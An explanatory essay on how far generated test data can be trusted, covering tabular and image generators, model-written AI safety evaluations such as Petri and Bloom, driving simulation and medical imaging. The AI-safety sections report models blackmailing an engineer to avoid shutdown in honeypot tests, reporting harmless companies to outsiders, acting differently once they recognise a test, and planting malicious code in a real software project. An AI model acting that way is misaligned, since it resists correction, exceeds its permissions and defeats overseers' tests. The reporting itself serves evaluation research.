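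A test can be poor even if its questions are valid. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had a language model recreate parts of two human-written reading tests. Researchers who compared edited passages generally preferred the generated ones because those followed the instructions better. But the generated versions were easier for language models than the originals and ranked the models differently.

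Image generators can also bring in outside information. In *GenSyn10* (2026), classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 recognised up to 96.86% of images that three generators produced from written prompts. This shows that the images are recognisable, but not that a classifier's accuracy on them would predict its accuracy on real photographs.

The table sorts the main results by where the generator's information came from.

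| Source sample | Estimating a score | Ranking models |
|---|---|---|
| Training images of the tested models | Typical error 29–44% of the spread between classifiers (Zhang and colleagues) | 90–93% of pairs in the right order |
| Training records of the tested models, in tables | Error rates 0.7–5.5 points too high (Hoang Thanh and colleagues) | Wrong model first with all three generators |
| Real records, with one generator supplying both training and test data | Mean score 0.841 instead of 0.738 (van Breugel and colleagues) | Top four of seven models reversed |
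| Real test set of 500 records | 46.5% error instead of 10.5% with CTGAN (Hoang Thanh and colleagues) | Best of three models placed last |
| Real test set plus statistics on a new population | 2.3 points out on average for British patients (van Breugel and colleagues) | Correct order |
| Text from outside the test set | Questions often too easy (Gill and colleagues) | Close agreement in some studies, a different order in others |

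Generated test sets preserved the ranking of models more often than their scores, but mainly when the models had been trained on real data and differed clearly in performance. Developers therefore have some reason to use generated cases to make a first choice between versions of a system. Showing that a system fails less than 1% of the time requires an accurate score, though, and most of the errors in the table's middle column are larger than one percentage point.

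## Safety tests written by language models for language models

The generators in most of those experiments were trained on a table whose rows anyone with access could count. A language model that writes safety tests was trained on a large share of the public internet, as were the system under test and, usually, the model that scores the replies. All three may also come from one developer. When Anthropic published benchmark results from its test generator Bloom in December 2025, its model Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the tests, simulated the users and scored the replies. Several of the 16 systems under test were also Claude models.

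Text that both the test writer and the system under test were trained on is a looser kind of shared sample than a half-recruited control arm, because the writer may have information the system lacks and the system's replies are real. But if a situation hardly appears in that text, the writer may never produce a test about it, and the system may handle it badly for the same reason.

### From a description to a score

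Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) generated 154 sets of test questions for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. For a given personality trait or goal, they had a language model write statements that someone with it would accept and others that such a person would reject. They filtered out poor examples, then asked the system under test whether it would say each statement. The expected answers were known in advance, so nobody had to judge the replies. Paid human raters found the questions highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. The tests also led to new findings, including that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinion back to them.

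Later tools simulate whole situations, because a yes-or-no answer about shutdown doesn't show what a system would do if it had access to a company's email. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language of what a researcher wants to investigate. A model called the auditor makes a plan and then talks to the system under test. The auditor can write the system's standing instructions, play the user, and invent software tools and their outputs. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the first published run, Anthropic applied 111 seeds to 14 models.

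Petri explores widely, while Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour appears. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot encourages delusions:

1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and writes an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.
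2. A model invents scenarios. In one, a user believes that they can communicate telepathically with their pet.
3. A model plays that user for five turns, trying to draw out the behaviour.
4. A judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared.

The main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues generated three suites of 100 scenarios per model for each of four behaviours. They say the whole set took only a few days to design and produce.

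Anthropic has included Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Petri's third version incorporates Bloom. Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026 to make the results more credible to other companies, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, includes more than 170 seeds.

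### The missing target population

The scenarios come from a model that was asked to get the chatbot to encourage delusions, and nobody has weighted them by how often they occur in use. An elicitation rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the chatbot encourages delusions in a fifth of its conversations, or even in a fifth of those with deluded users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could plausibly draw out the behaviour, and that number is "largely arbitrary".

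The number of scores can also overstate the number of independent cases. For the Petri 2.0 results, Anthropic ran 181 seeds on each model with two auditors and had three judges score every transcript, producing 1,086 scores per model. If all six scores for a seed tended to agree, an analyst who treated them as independent would report a standard error about 2.4 times too small.

The same problem can be seen in Bloom, where a diversity setting of 0.2 gives a suite of 50 cases only ten distinct scenarios, with five versions of each. Gupta and colleagues found that many scenarios produced the behaviour either almost always or almost never, so results for versions of one scenario must be strongly correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, the 50 cases are equivalent to about 12 independent ones by Kaur's formula for repeated variants. For an elicitation rate of 40%, that raises the standard error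 from about 7 percentage points to 14.

Generating the whole suite again gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues report generally small variation across three suites, but the same model wrote all three, so anything it consistently omits would be missing from each.

### The toolmakers' checks against human judgement

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which they acknowledge probably improved the two models' results.

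The forty transcripts were chosen to cover the whole range of scores. That makes agreement look better than it would in ordinary use, where most transcripts of a well-behaved system would score low and the judge would have to pick out a few bad ones. Forty transcripts are also far too few to tell whether a judge wrongly flags 1% or 3% of acceptable replies, and for a rare failure that difference could decide the result. Testers can correct for such errors with human verdicts, but the verdicts must be on replies like the ones they are counting.

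The second check used models with known faults. The researchers instructed Claude models to behave in one of ten odd ways, such as flattering the user or becoming steadily more cheerful. Without seeing those instructions, Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model did about as often as the altered one.

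This shows that the pipeline works, but the test was easy because the researchers used the same written description to instruct the altered model and to tell Bloom what to look for. A fault that arises by accident during training comes with no description, and it may appear only in situations that neither the researcher nor the test writer has thought of.

Model-written tests have sometimes ranked systems in the same or almost the same order as tests built by other means. For general ability, *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* found almost the same ranking on generated and human-written questions. For safety, Gupta and colleagues used a test generated by Bloom to measure how strongly four Claude models favoured options attributed to themselves. The test ranked the models in the same order as the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report published at its release). Four models can be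 ranked in 24 orders, so a match by chance is unlikely. But the two tests weren't independent, because Bloom had received four example transcripts modelled on the original evaluation.

When the researchers changed how much reasoning the evaluator model did, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased in that ranking, but the other three models changed places. Agreement between the settings was 0.38 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, which isn't significantly better than chance. A developer could therefore rely on Bloom to identify the least biased of these models, but hardly to rank the other three.

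### Mistakes that models have in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or the same design had more mistakes in common. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so using a judge model from another company is only a partial remedy.

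Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a version of

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would then agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher scores to systems whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

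The effect on a safety estimate could be large. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 2% of its replies, and the tester checks a judge model on bad advice written by doctors. The judge misses 20% of it, so the tester expects a measured rate of about 1.6%. But the chatbot's bad advice comes largely from misconceptions that both models learned from the same text, and the judge misses 70% of it. The measured rate is only 0.6%. The tester would need doctors to read the chatbot's own replies to discover the problem.

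A model can also have an advantage on test questions it wrote. *Silencer* (2025) documents these inflated scores and traces them to the choice of subjects, the style of the language and wrong answers in the key. If a model's error goes into the answer key, the model will later be marked correct for repeating it. Combining questions from several models reduced the advantage to almost nothing and raised the correlation with a good human-written benchmark from 0.655 to 0.833. *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-generated Translation Benchmarks* (2025) found that a model gained both from translating text it had written and from judging the translations, and that the two effects reinforced each other. The advantage arose partly because the generated text was too uniform.

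These experiments mostly used questions with right answers, and models may share more or fewer blind spots when the question is how an agent should behave. Bloom's results show that the choice of test writer matters there too. Gupta and colleagues asked several models to write political questions. GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. The researchers also varied the model that plays the user when testing an altered model that became steadily more cheerful. With most models as the user, the altered model's score differed from the normal model's by about six points on the ten-point scale, but with GPT-5 the gap was only one point. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model barely had the fault.

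Shared training text can also create failures that would be rare in real use. Anthropic used Petri to place models in fictional companies, give them routine work and hide evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders even when the activity was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models were following familiar story patterns. The auditor was trained on the same stories as the model it tests, so a test may partly measure how both continue a plot.

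### Training on cases like the test

Developers use generated cases to correct models as well as to test them, and the two uses interfere with each other. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this using fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly. In one, an AI system about to be shut down can blackmail an engineer. Such planted opportunities are called honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three honeypot tests.

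The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas very close to those in the test, and trained the model on the transcripts in which the AI resisted temptation. They then tried better responses, in which the AI also explained its values. Finally, they switched to data in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the honeypot tests |
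|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI resists | about 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI resists and explains why | about 30 | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI resists and explains why | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The last two rows do equally well on the honeypot tests but differ on a separate automated audit. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on this audit, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues call this direct training risky because it makes problems harder to detect but does little to remove them. They report a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its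 training.

This resembles the leak that van Breugel and colleagues found when one generator supplied both the training and the test records. An automated audit exposed the difference because its scenarios were unlike the training data, so the remedy didn't require human test writers.

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4 had learned good conduct mainly in ordinary chat, and that it treated honeypot prompts as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. In line with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehavior. If they are right, a honeypot reveals a gap in training, but the rate of misbehavior it measures depends on how much the scenario reads like fiction.

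### How often models recognise a test

A generated scenario can be so implausible that the model recognizes it as a test. When Gupta and colleagues ran their four benchmarks in late 2025, only four of the 16 models regularly remarked that they might be in a test. A year later, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

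Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, because it measures something narrower. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that an investigator model with access to the system's internal workings reviews each audit transcript. A transcript counts only if signs of test recognition seem connected to a concrete choice the system made. The corresponding figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. This is a good objection, because the size of the error depends on how much the behaviour changes, which a recognition rate doesn't measure. A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it does in use, in which case recognition would cause no error.

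In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a honeypot task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34% without the line. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, since it came from a couple of days' work on one task. If it holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its misconduct several times over, though the same test would have been nearly accurate for Fable 5.1.

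In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found an error in the opposite direction. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond, and compared each model's decisions in safety tests with those in comparable situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. In an experiment, stating only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose of the test improved performance substantially, and naming a wrong purpose lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. An agent might mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and continue despite a warning.

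The two results may be compatible. The line peralice added mentions agent behaviour, which comes close to naming the purpose of a honeypot. But the models and tasks differed, and testers can't yet assume that recognising a test makes a new model look safer.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat a failure as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, since a model can also mistake the real world for a simulation. They replayed in simulation an incident from July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test run by AISI, tried to plant malicious code in a real software project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. In the replays, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, on grounds that didn't support that conclusion. It also often attacked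 in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

### Making the tests more realistic

Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more convincing in two ways. Researchers rewrote the seeds, adding concrete names and background so that the auditor had less to invent. A second model checked each of the auditor's messages and sent implausible ones back to be rewritten. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced how often the models said they recognized the test by a median of 21.7%, the checker by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, and Anthropic has no firm evidence about how often models recognize a test without saying so.

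Some signs of a test can't be removed without changing what it tests. An offer of unusual power or a folder of secret documents may look suspicious, but it is also the temptation under study. In the more realistic versions of the tests, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity, because it now came later and among more routine material. A fall in the failure rate after a test becomes more realistic therefore has at least two explanations, better conduct and missed opportunities, and only reading the transcripts can separate them.

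Anthropic built Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, to take more of the test from real products. Dish uses the model's actual standing instructions and surrounding software, but the auditor still invents the users and their problems.

Recorded conversations, as used in the ChatGPT forecasts by Williams and colleagues, replace those as well and are much harder for a model to recognise as a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now lists this method, under the name deployment simulation, alongside fixed test sets, monitoring and adversarial audits. Its results have also been compared with what models did after release, which is rarely done for Petri and Bloom scores.

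The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates makes the result look more impressive than it is. Some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, and any method that gets these differences roughly right will score a high correlation on a logarithmic scale. A safety team mostly wants to know what has changed since the last model, and the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall at predicting this than assuming no change.

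Records of real use can also show how far off a model-written test is. OpenAI is starting to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured, which could in principle let testers adjust the next model's scores. But an adjustment based on one model would have to work for the next, and the gap varied among the six models Hsu and Arnesen studied and can be measured for a new model only after release.

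## Rare failures and generated scenes in driving and medical imaging

Nobody knows how often Bloom's scenarios occur in real conversations, but engineers who test self-driving cars can use recorded traffic to estimate how often a scene occurs, and can later compare their simulations with real driving. Developers of medical imaging software can compare generated scans with real ones.

### Rare crashes and importance sampling

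The average American driver has about 1.9 crashes per million miles, according to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). Estimating a crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes. A car as safe as the average driver would have to cover nearly 16 million miles to have that many, and its engineers would have to start again after every major software update. Severe crashes are even rarer, and Feng and colleagues note that showing a car to be as safe as a human driver can take hundreds of billions of miles.

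Simulated miles are cheap, but most of them are as uneventful as real ones. Importance sampling gets round this by making dangerous situations far more common in the simulator than in traffic, then giving each resulting crash a smaller weight:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ Cᵢ × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated drives, and Cᵢ is 1 if drive i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that drive in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the simulator.

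Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the system under test crashes on 5% of those trips and on no others. Its true crash rate is five per million trips, so ordinary simulation would take about six million trips to produce 30 crashes. If the tester makes the cut-in happen on half of all trips, 1,200 trips are enough. Each crash is then weighted by the cut-in's true frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 30 × 0.0002/1,200, which is again five per million.

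A real drive involves many vehicles making many small decisions. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, each of the other vehicles could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations every tenth of a second. The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for all these decisions, so if every vehicle drove aggressively all the time, the weights would vary so much that the estimate would be useless. The researchers therefore let almost every vehicle drive normally. At critical moments, a neural network set the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle would make a hostile move. They trained the network only on moments when a crash was close, discarding the other 99.8% in the two-lane highway simulation.

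They also drove a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. The table shows how many drives they needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Importance sampling | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
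| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues checked the weighted crash rate against 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic, and the two agreed. That benchmark contains only about 37 crashes, so it can confirm the total rate fairly well but provides little evidence about any one type of crash. The comparison still showed that another way of training the network gave a crash rate that was too low. The most impressive speed-ups can't be checked this way, because nobody can drive 25 million times around a test track. If a rare kind of crash didn't occur in the 156 drives, the spread of their results wouldn't reveal the omission.

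Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the crash rate in ordinary simulated traffic. The simulated vehicles follow a model based on recorded driving, and the researchers assume that this model represents real traffic. The study varies the movements of vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. Importance sampling therefore estimates the simulated crash rate thousands of times faster, but does not bring the estimate any closer to the real crash rate. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, every weight for a cut-in is half what it should be.

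### A scene recorded twice in 20,000 miles

Suppose engineers have recorded 20,000 miles of city driving, and a cyclist swerves out from behind a parked van twice. They generate 100,000 versions of the scene, and the car hits the cyclist in 5% of them. The estimated crash rate from this type of scene is

(2/20,000) × 0.05 = 5 per million miles

With so many generated versions, the 95% interval for the 5% is very narrow, from about 4.9% to 5.1%. The frequency of the scene is much less certain because it comes from two sightings. Two sightings are compatible with an average of anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 per 20,000 miles, so the scene could occur as rarely as once in 83,000 miles or about 30 times as often, once in 2,800.

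The crash rate has the same uncertainty, ranging from about 0.6 to 18 per million miles. At the lower end, this scene would cause about a third as many crashes as the average driver has from all causes, and at the upper end more than nine times as many. Generating a billion versions of the scene would leave this range essentially unchanged.

To narrow the range to a factor of two, the engineers would need about 35 sightings, or some 350,000 miles of driving if the scene really occurs once every 10,000 miles. Cameras on ordinary cars or lamp posts could also count swerving cyclists, provided they covered the kinds of street where the self-driving car will drive.

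Even a factor of 30 holds only if the generated versions have the right mix of conditions, such as wet and dry roads. Two sightings are far too few to estimate that mix, and a generator fitted to them can't supply the missing information.

### Driving scenes from a world model

A generator trained on data from beyond a company's own fleet can at least produce situations that the fleet has never encountered. Waymo (2026) says in announcing the Waymo World Model that most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data. The Waymo World Model is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos and generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data (distance measurements from laser pulses) as well as camera images. The model can generate a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or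 an elephant in the road.

Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or make the car take a different route than it did on a recorded drive. For instance, they can ask whether the car could safely have gone ahead when it actually gave way. Older methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings fail when the simulated route differs too much from the real one, because the cameras did not record everything visible from the new route.

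Generating rare scenes is a powerful way to find faults, and a confirmed collision with an elephant is a fault however rare elephants are. It doesn't provide a crash rate, because videos collected for their variety don't show how often elephants or floods occur on the streets where Waymo operates. Weather records could supply the frequency of floods, but for other scenes the engineers would need to count how often they occur in traffic.

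Waymo had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles by February 2026, enough to measure the rates of common crashes, although older versions of its software drove many of those miles. It would expect to have seen an event that happens once in 100 million miles only about twice, which leaves the rate of that event uncertain by the same factor of 30.

The announcement doesn't compare simulated results with real driving. The company could check its simulator by making forecasts, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT's misbehaviour. Before entering a new city, it could publish the rate of hard braking that the simulator predicts, then compare it with the rate on the road. Agreement would be reassuring about ordinary traffic, but fatal crashes are too rare to check this way.

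### Mammograms built from anatomy and physics

Medical imaging offers a similar choice between generators that learn from recordings and simulators that people build from knowledge. The FDA, which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, has worked on simulators. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues at the agency present M-SYNTH, a collection of about 45,000 simulated mammograms (breast X-rays), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset* (2023).

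Each mammogram starts as a three-dimensional digital breast made of fat and glandular tissue. A program compresses it as a mammography machine would, adds a mass in half the cases, and follows simulated X-ray photons through the tissue to a detector. The 1,200 digital breasts have four levels of density, and the masses vary in size and density. The program takes each image at five radiation doses, which doctors could not ethically do with a patient. The tester also knows exactly where every mass is, information that is often missing from real patients' records.

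Like the physicist who knew the shape of the bell curve, the builders use knowledge that isn't in any sample of patient images. Some evidence suggests that this knowledge is sound. Sizikova and colleagues cite an earlier simulated trial that used the same software and reproduced the result of a clinical study comparing two types of breast imaging in hundreds of women.

The researchers trained an AI model on 410 real mammograms and tested it on M-SYNTH. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with a mass than to a random image without one. The model did worse than models trained on M-SYNTH, but it showed similar trends. Larger and denser masses were easier to find, and detection was usually hardest in dense breasts, as doctors would expect.

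This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because all the test images in the comparison were simulated. It shows that models trained on real images and models trained on simulated images do poorly on similar simulated cases, but not how closely a model's AUC on M-SYNTH matches its AUC on patients. FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* attributes the lower performance to differences between simulated and real images, but a model trained on only 410 images might also do poorly on new patients. Each test condition had 50 images, so an AUC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.06.

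Kim et al. (2024), in *S-SYNTH*, tested a skin simulator more directly by applying models that outline skin lesions to both real and simulated images. Rounder lesions were easier to outline in both. However, S-SYNTH doesn't represent any particular disease, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model misses melanoma.

Simulated tests also can't check how a model handles features their builders left out. M-SYNTH contains no clusters of microcalcifications, the tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of breast cancer, so a model that misses every such cluster would score no lower on this test.

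### Generators fitted to patient images

In *T-SYNTH*, FDA researchers Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025) explain why they prefer simulators to generators fitted to scans. Such a generator can't learn details that the scanner didn't record, and it reproduces mistakes people made when labelling the images. It can also copy the gaps in its source sample, which are often the gaps that developers want to fill.

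Simulated images aren't always more useful than generated ones, though. The FDA tested T-SYNTH, a later set of simulated breast images, as additional training data. According to the agency's catalogue, T-SYNTH was more useful than images from a general diffusion model but less useful than images from a fine-tuned one.

Testing a diagnostic model on images from a fitted generator can give a badly wrong estimate of how often the model fails. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), a classifier recognised 98.8% of 1,061 real melanomas but only 83% of 1,000 generated ones. A tester with only the generated images would report that it misses 17% of melanomas, about 14 times the rate on real images. Some of the generated images may not look like melanoma, in which case the classifier was right to reject them. By contrast, *Informative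 sample generation using class aware generative adversarial networks* (2019) reports no significant difference between a chest X-ray classifier's performance on real and generated images.

*Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) examines whether melanoma classifiers work equally well for different groups of patients. Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues trained a diffusion model on about 500,000 images from ISIC, a public archive of skin lesions, and generated 850 melanomas for each of 96 combinations of sex, age and skin type. They compared three existing classifiers on these images and on a separate set of real ones. The table shows the share of melanomas that each classifier detected.

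| Classifier | Real images, men | Real images, women | Generated images, men | Generated images, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | 24% | 18% | 6% | 5% |
| MelaNet | 63% | 54% | 67% | 66% |
| SkinLesionDensenet | 37% | 53% | 43% | 53% |

Watanabe and colleagues stress that the generated images reproduced the direction of the difference between the sexes for all three classifiers. But DeepGuide detected about a quarter as many melanomas in the generated images as in the real ones, while MelaNet detected more. DeepGuide is the only one of the three not trained on ISIC, the source of the generator's training data. The other two may have had an advantage on images that resembled their training data.

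Sampling error makes the agreement on direction less impressive. The published rates are consistent with a real test set of 284 melanomas from men and 166 from women, which gives each difference between the sexes a standard error of four to five percentage points. Only SkinLesionDensenet's 16-point difference is clearly more than chance.

The generated set has 40,800 images for each sex, so its standard errors are about a third of a point or less. For MelaNet, it gives a difference of 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8. The real images give a difference of 8.8 points, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 18. The interval from the generated images is much narrower, but it only describes uncertainty about the patients the generator produces.

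The results by skin type are harder to interpret. Skin types run from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and MelaNet did worst on type IV in the generated images and type V in the real ones. The generated skin didn't become steadily darker as the requested type increased. Watanabe and colleagues found the same in real photographs, where lighting and camera settings vary, but the inconsistency leaves some doubt about whether the generated groups represent patients with those skin types.

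### Editing one feature of a real image

Testers can change one feature of a real scan instead of generating a whole patient. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used this method on models that detect a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it by inserting a drain, so a drain nearly always appeared alongside a pneumothorax in the training images, and a model could score well by detecting the drain.

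The researchers used a diffusion model to remove the pneumothorax from real X-rays and leave the drain. This model had learned the same association from its own training images, and with ordinary editing methods it tended to remove the drain as well. The researchers therefore marked which part of each image had to change and which had to stay. The detector was right on 93% of the ordinary test images but on only 18% of about 630 edited ones.

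The edits might have left traces that confused the detector, so the researchers also tested a second model trained to locate both the pneumothorax and the drain. It was right on 94% of the ordinary images and 82% of the edited ones. Since it was still right on most of the edited images, poor image quality can't explain most of the first model's drop in accuracy.

They found a similar fault in a Covid-19 detector whose positive and negative training images came from different hospitals. Its accuracy was 99% on a real test set with the same split between hospitals, but 5.5% on images edited to remove the signs of disease and keep the markings of the hospital that supplied the positives. A second detector, trained on positive and negative images from one source, scored 74% on the real set and 76% on the edited images.

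These experiments reveal a fault and its cause, which is more than a failure rate shows. But Pérez-García and colleagues warn that the fall in accuracy may not match the fall in a clinic, because the quality of the edits varies. The real pneumothorax test set contained only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, but these would have been enough to reveal the problem, since a model that is right on 93% of such images would almost never get 13 of 16 wrong. The 630 edited images are more useful for showing that the drain causes the errors.

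Editing medical images no longer requires a specially trained medical generator. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) used Nano Banana, a general-purpose image model, to add a mosaic-like pattern to photographs of the retina. A diagnostic model's probability for the correct disease fell from 0.996 to 0.822. A fall of that size usually wouldn't change the diagnosis, but it shows that the model is affected by the pattern, which is irrelevant to the disease.

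### What regulators require

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 accepts simulation as part of the evidence for approving fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible, which includes validating them against physical tests and describing the remaining uncertainty. Physical tests can show that a simulated car brakes like the real one, but estimating a crash rate also requires evidence of how often hazards occur in traffic, such as a cyclist swerving out from behind a van.

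In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled products, including imaging devices, the FDA asks companies that submit synthetic data to explain fully how they generated the data and why the data suit the purpose. It also recommends test data that represent the intended patients and are independent of the training data, for example because they come from different clinical sites. A company would have trouble showing this independence if its test images came from a generator fitted to the device's own training images. M-SYNTH is independent of a company's training data, but the company would still have to show that results on simulated breasts apply to its patients.

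The draft also warns that a test may not expose a model's reliance on a misleading feature if the training and test data share that feature. This happened with the Covid-19 detector. Edited images are one way to break the link between the feature and the diagnosis.

The guidance was still a draft on 22 October 2026, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, and FDA has put the final version on the secondary list of its agenda for device guidance. FDA's catalogue says that M-SYNTH, one of the agency's own simulators, "cannot fully replace real patient data" and recommends it for comparing AI tools. FDA also tells companies that it has not formally qualified the tools in the catalogue or evaluated whether they suit any specific use, so a company can't treat FDA's listing of a tool as evidence that a simulated test is valid.

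## Correcting generated results with a small real sample

A few hundred real cases are usually too few to establish a low failure rate, but they can correct an estimate based on many cheaper results. Suppose a language model judges 100,000 replies from a medical chatbot, and doctors and the model both judge another 300, picked at random. Comparing their verdicts on the 300 gives an estimate of the model's average error, which the tester can subtract from the failure rate the model found in the 100,000. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, or PPI.

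### Subtracting the judge's average error

Let n be the number of replies with trusted verdicts and N the number that only the judge has assessed. For reply j, sⱼ is 1 if the doctors call it a failure and 0 if they don't, and s̃ⱼ is the judge's verdict on the same scale. In the notation of Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, the estimate and its variance are

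estimate = (1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

variance = Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n

The sum over i covers the N replies that only the judge has assessed, and the sum over j covers the n replies that the doctors have also read. When N is very large, Var(s̃)/N is close to zero, and the precision then depends on how often the judge and the doctors disagree.

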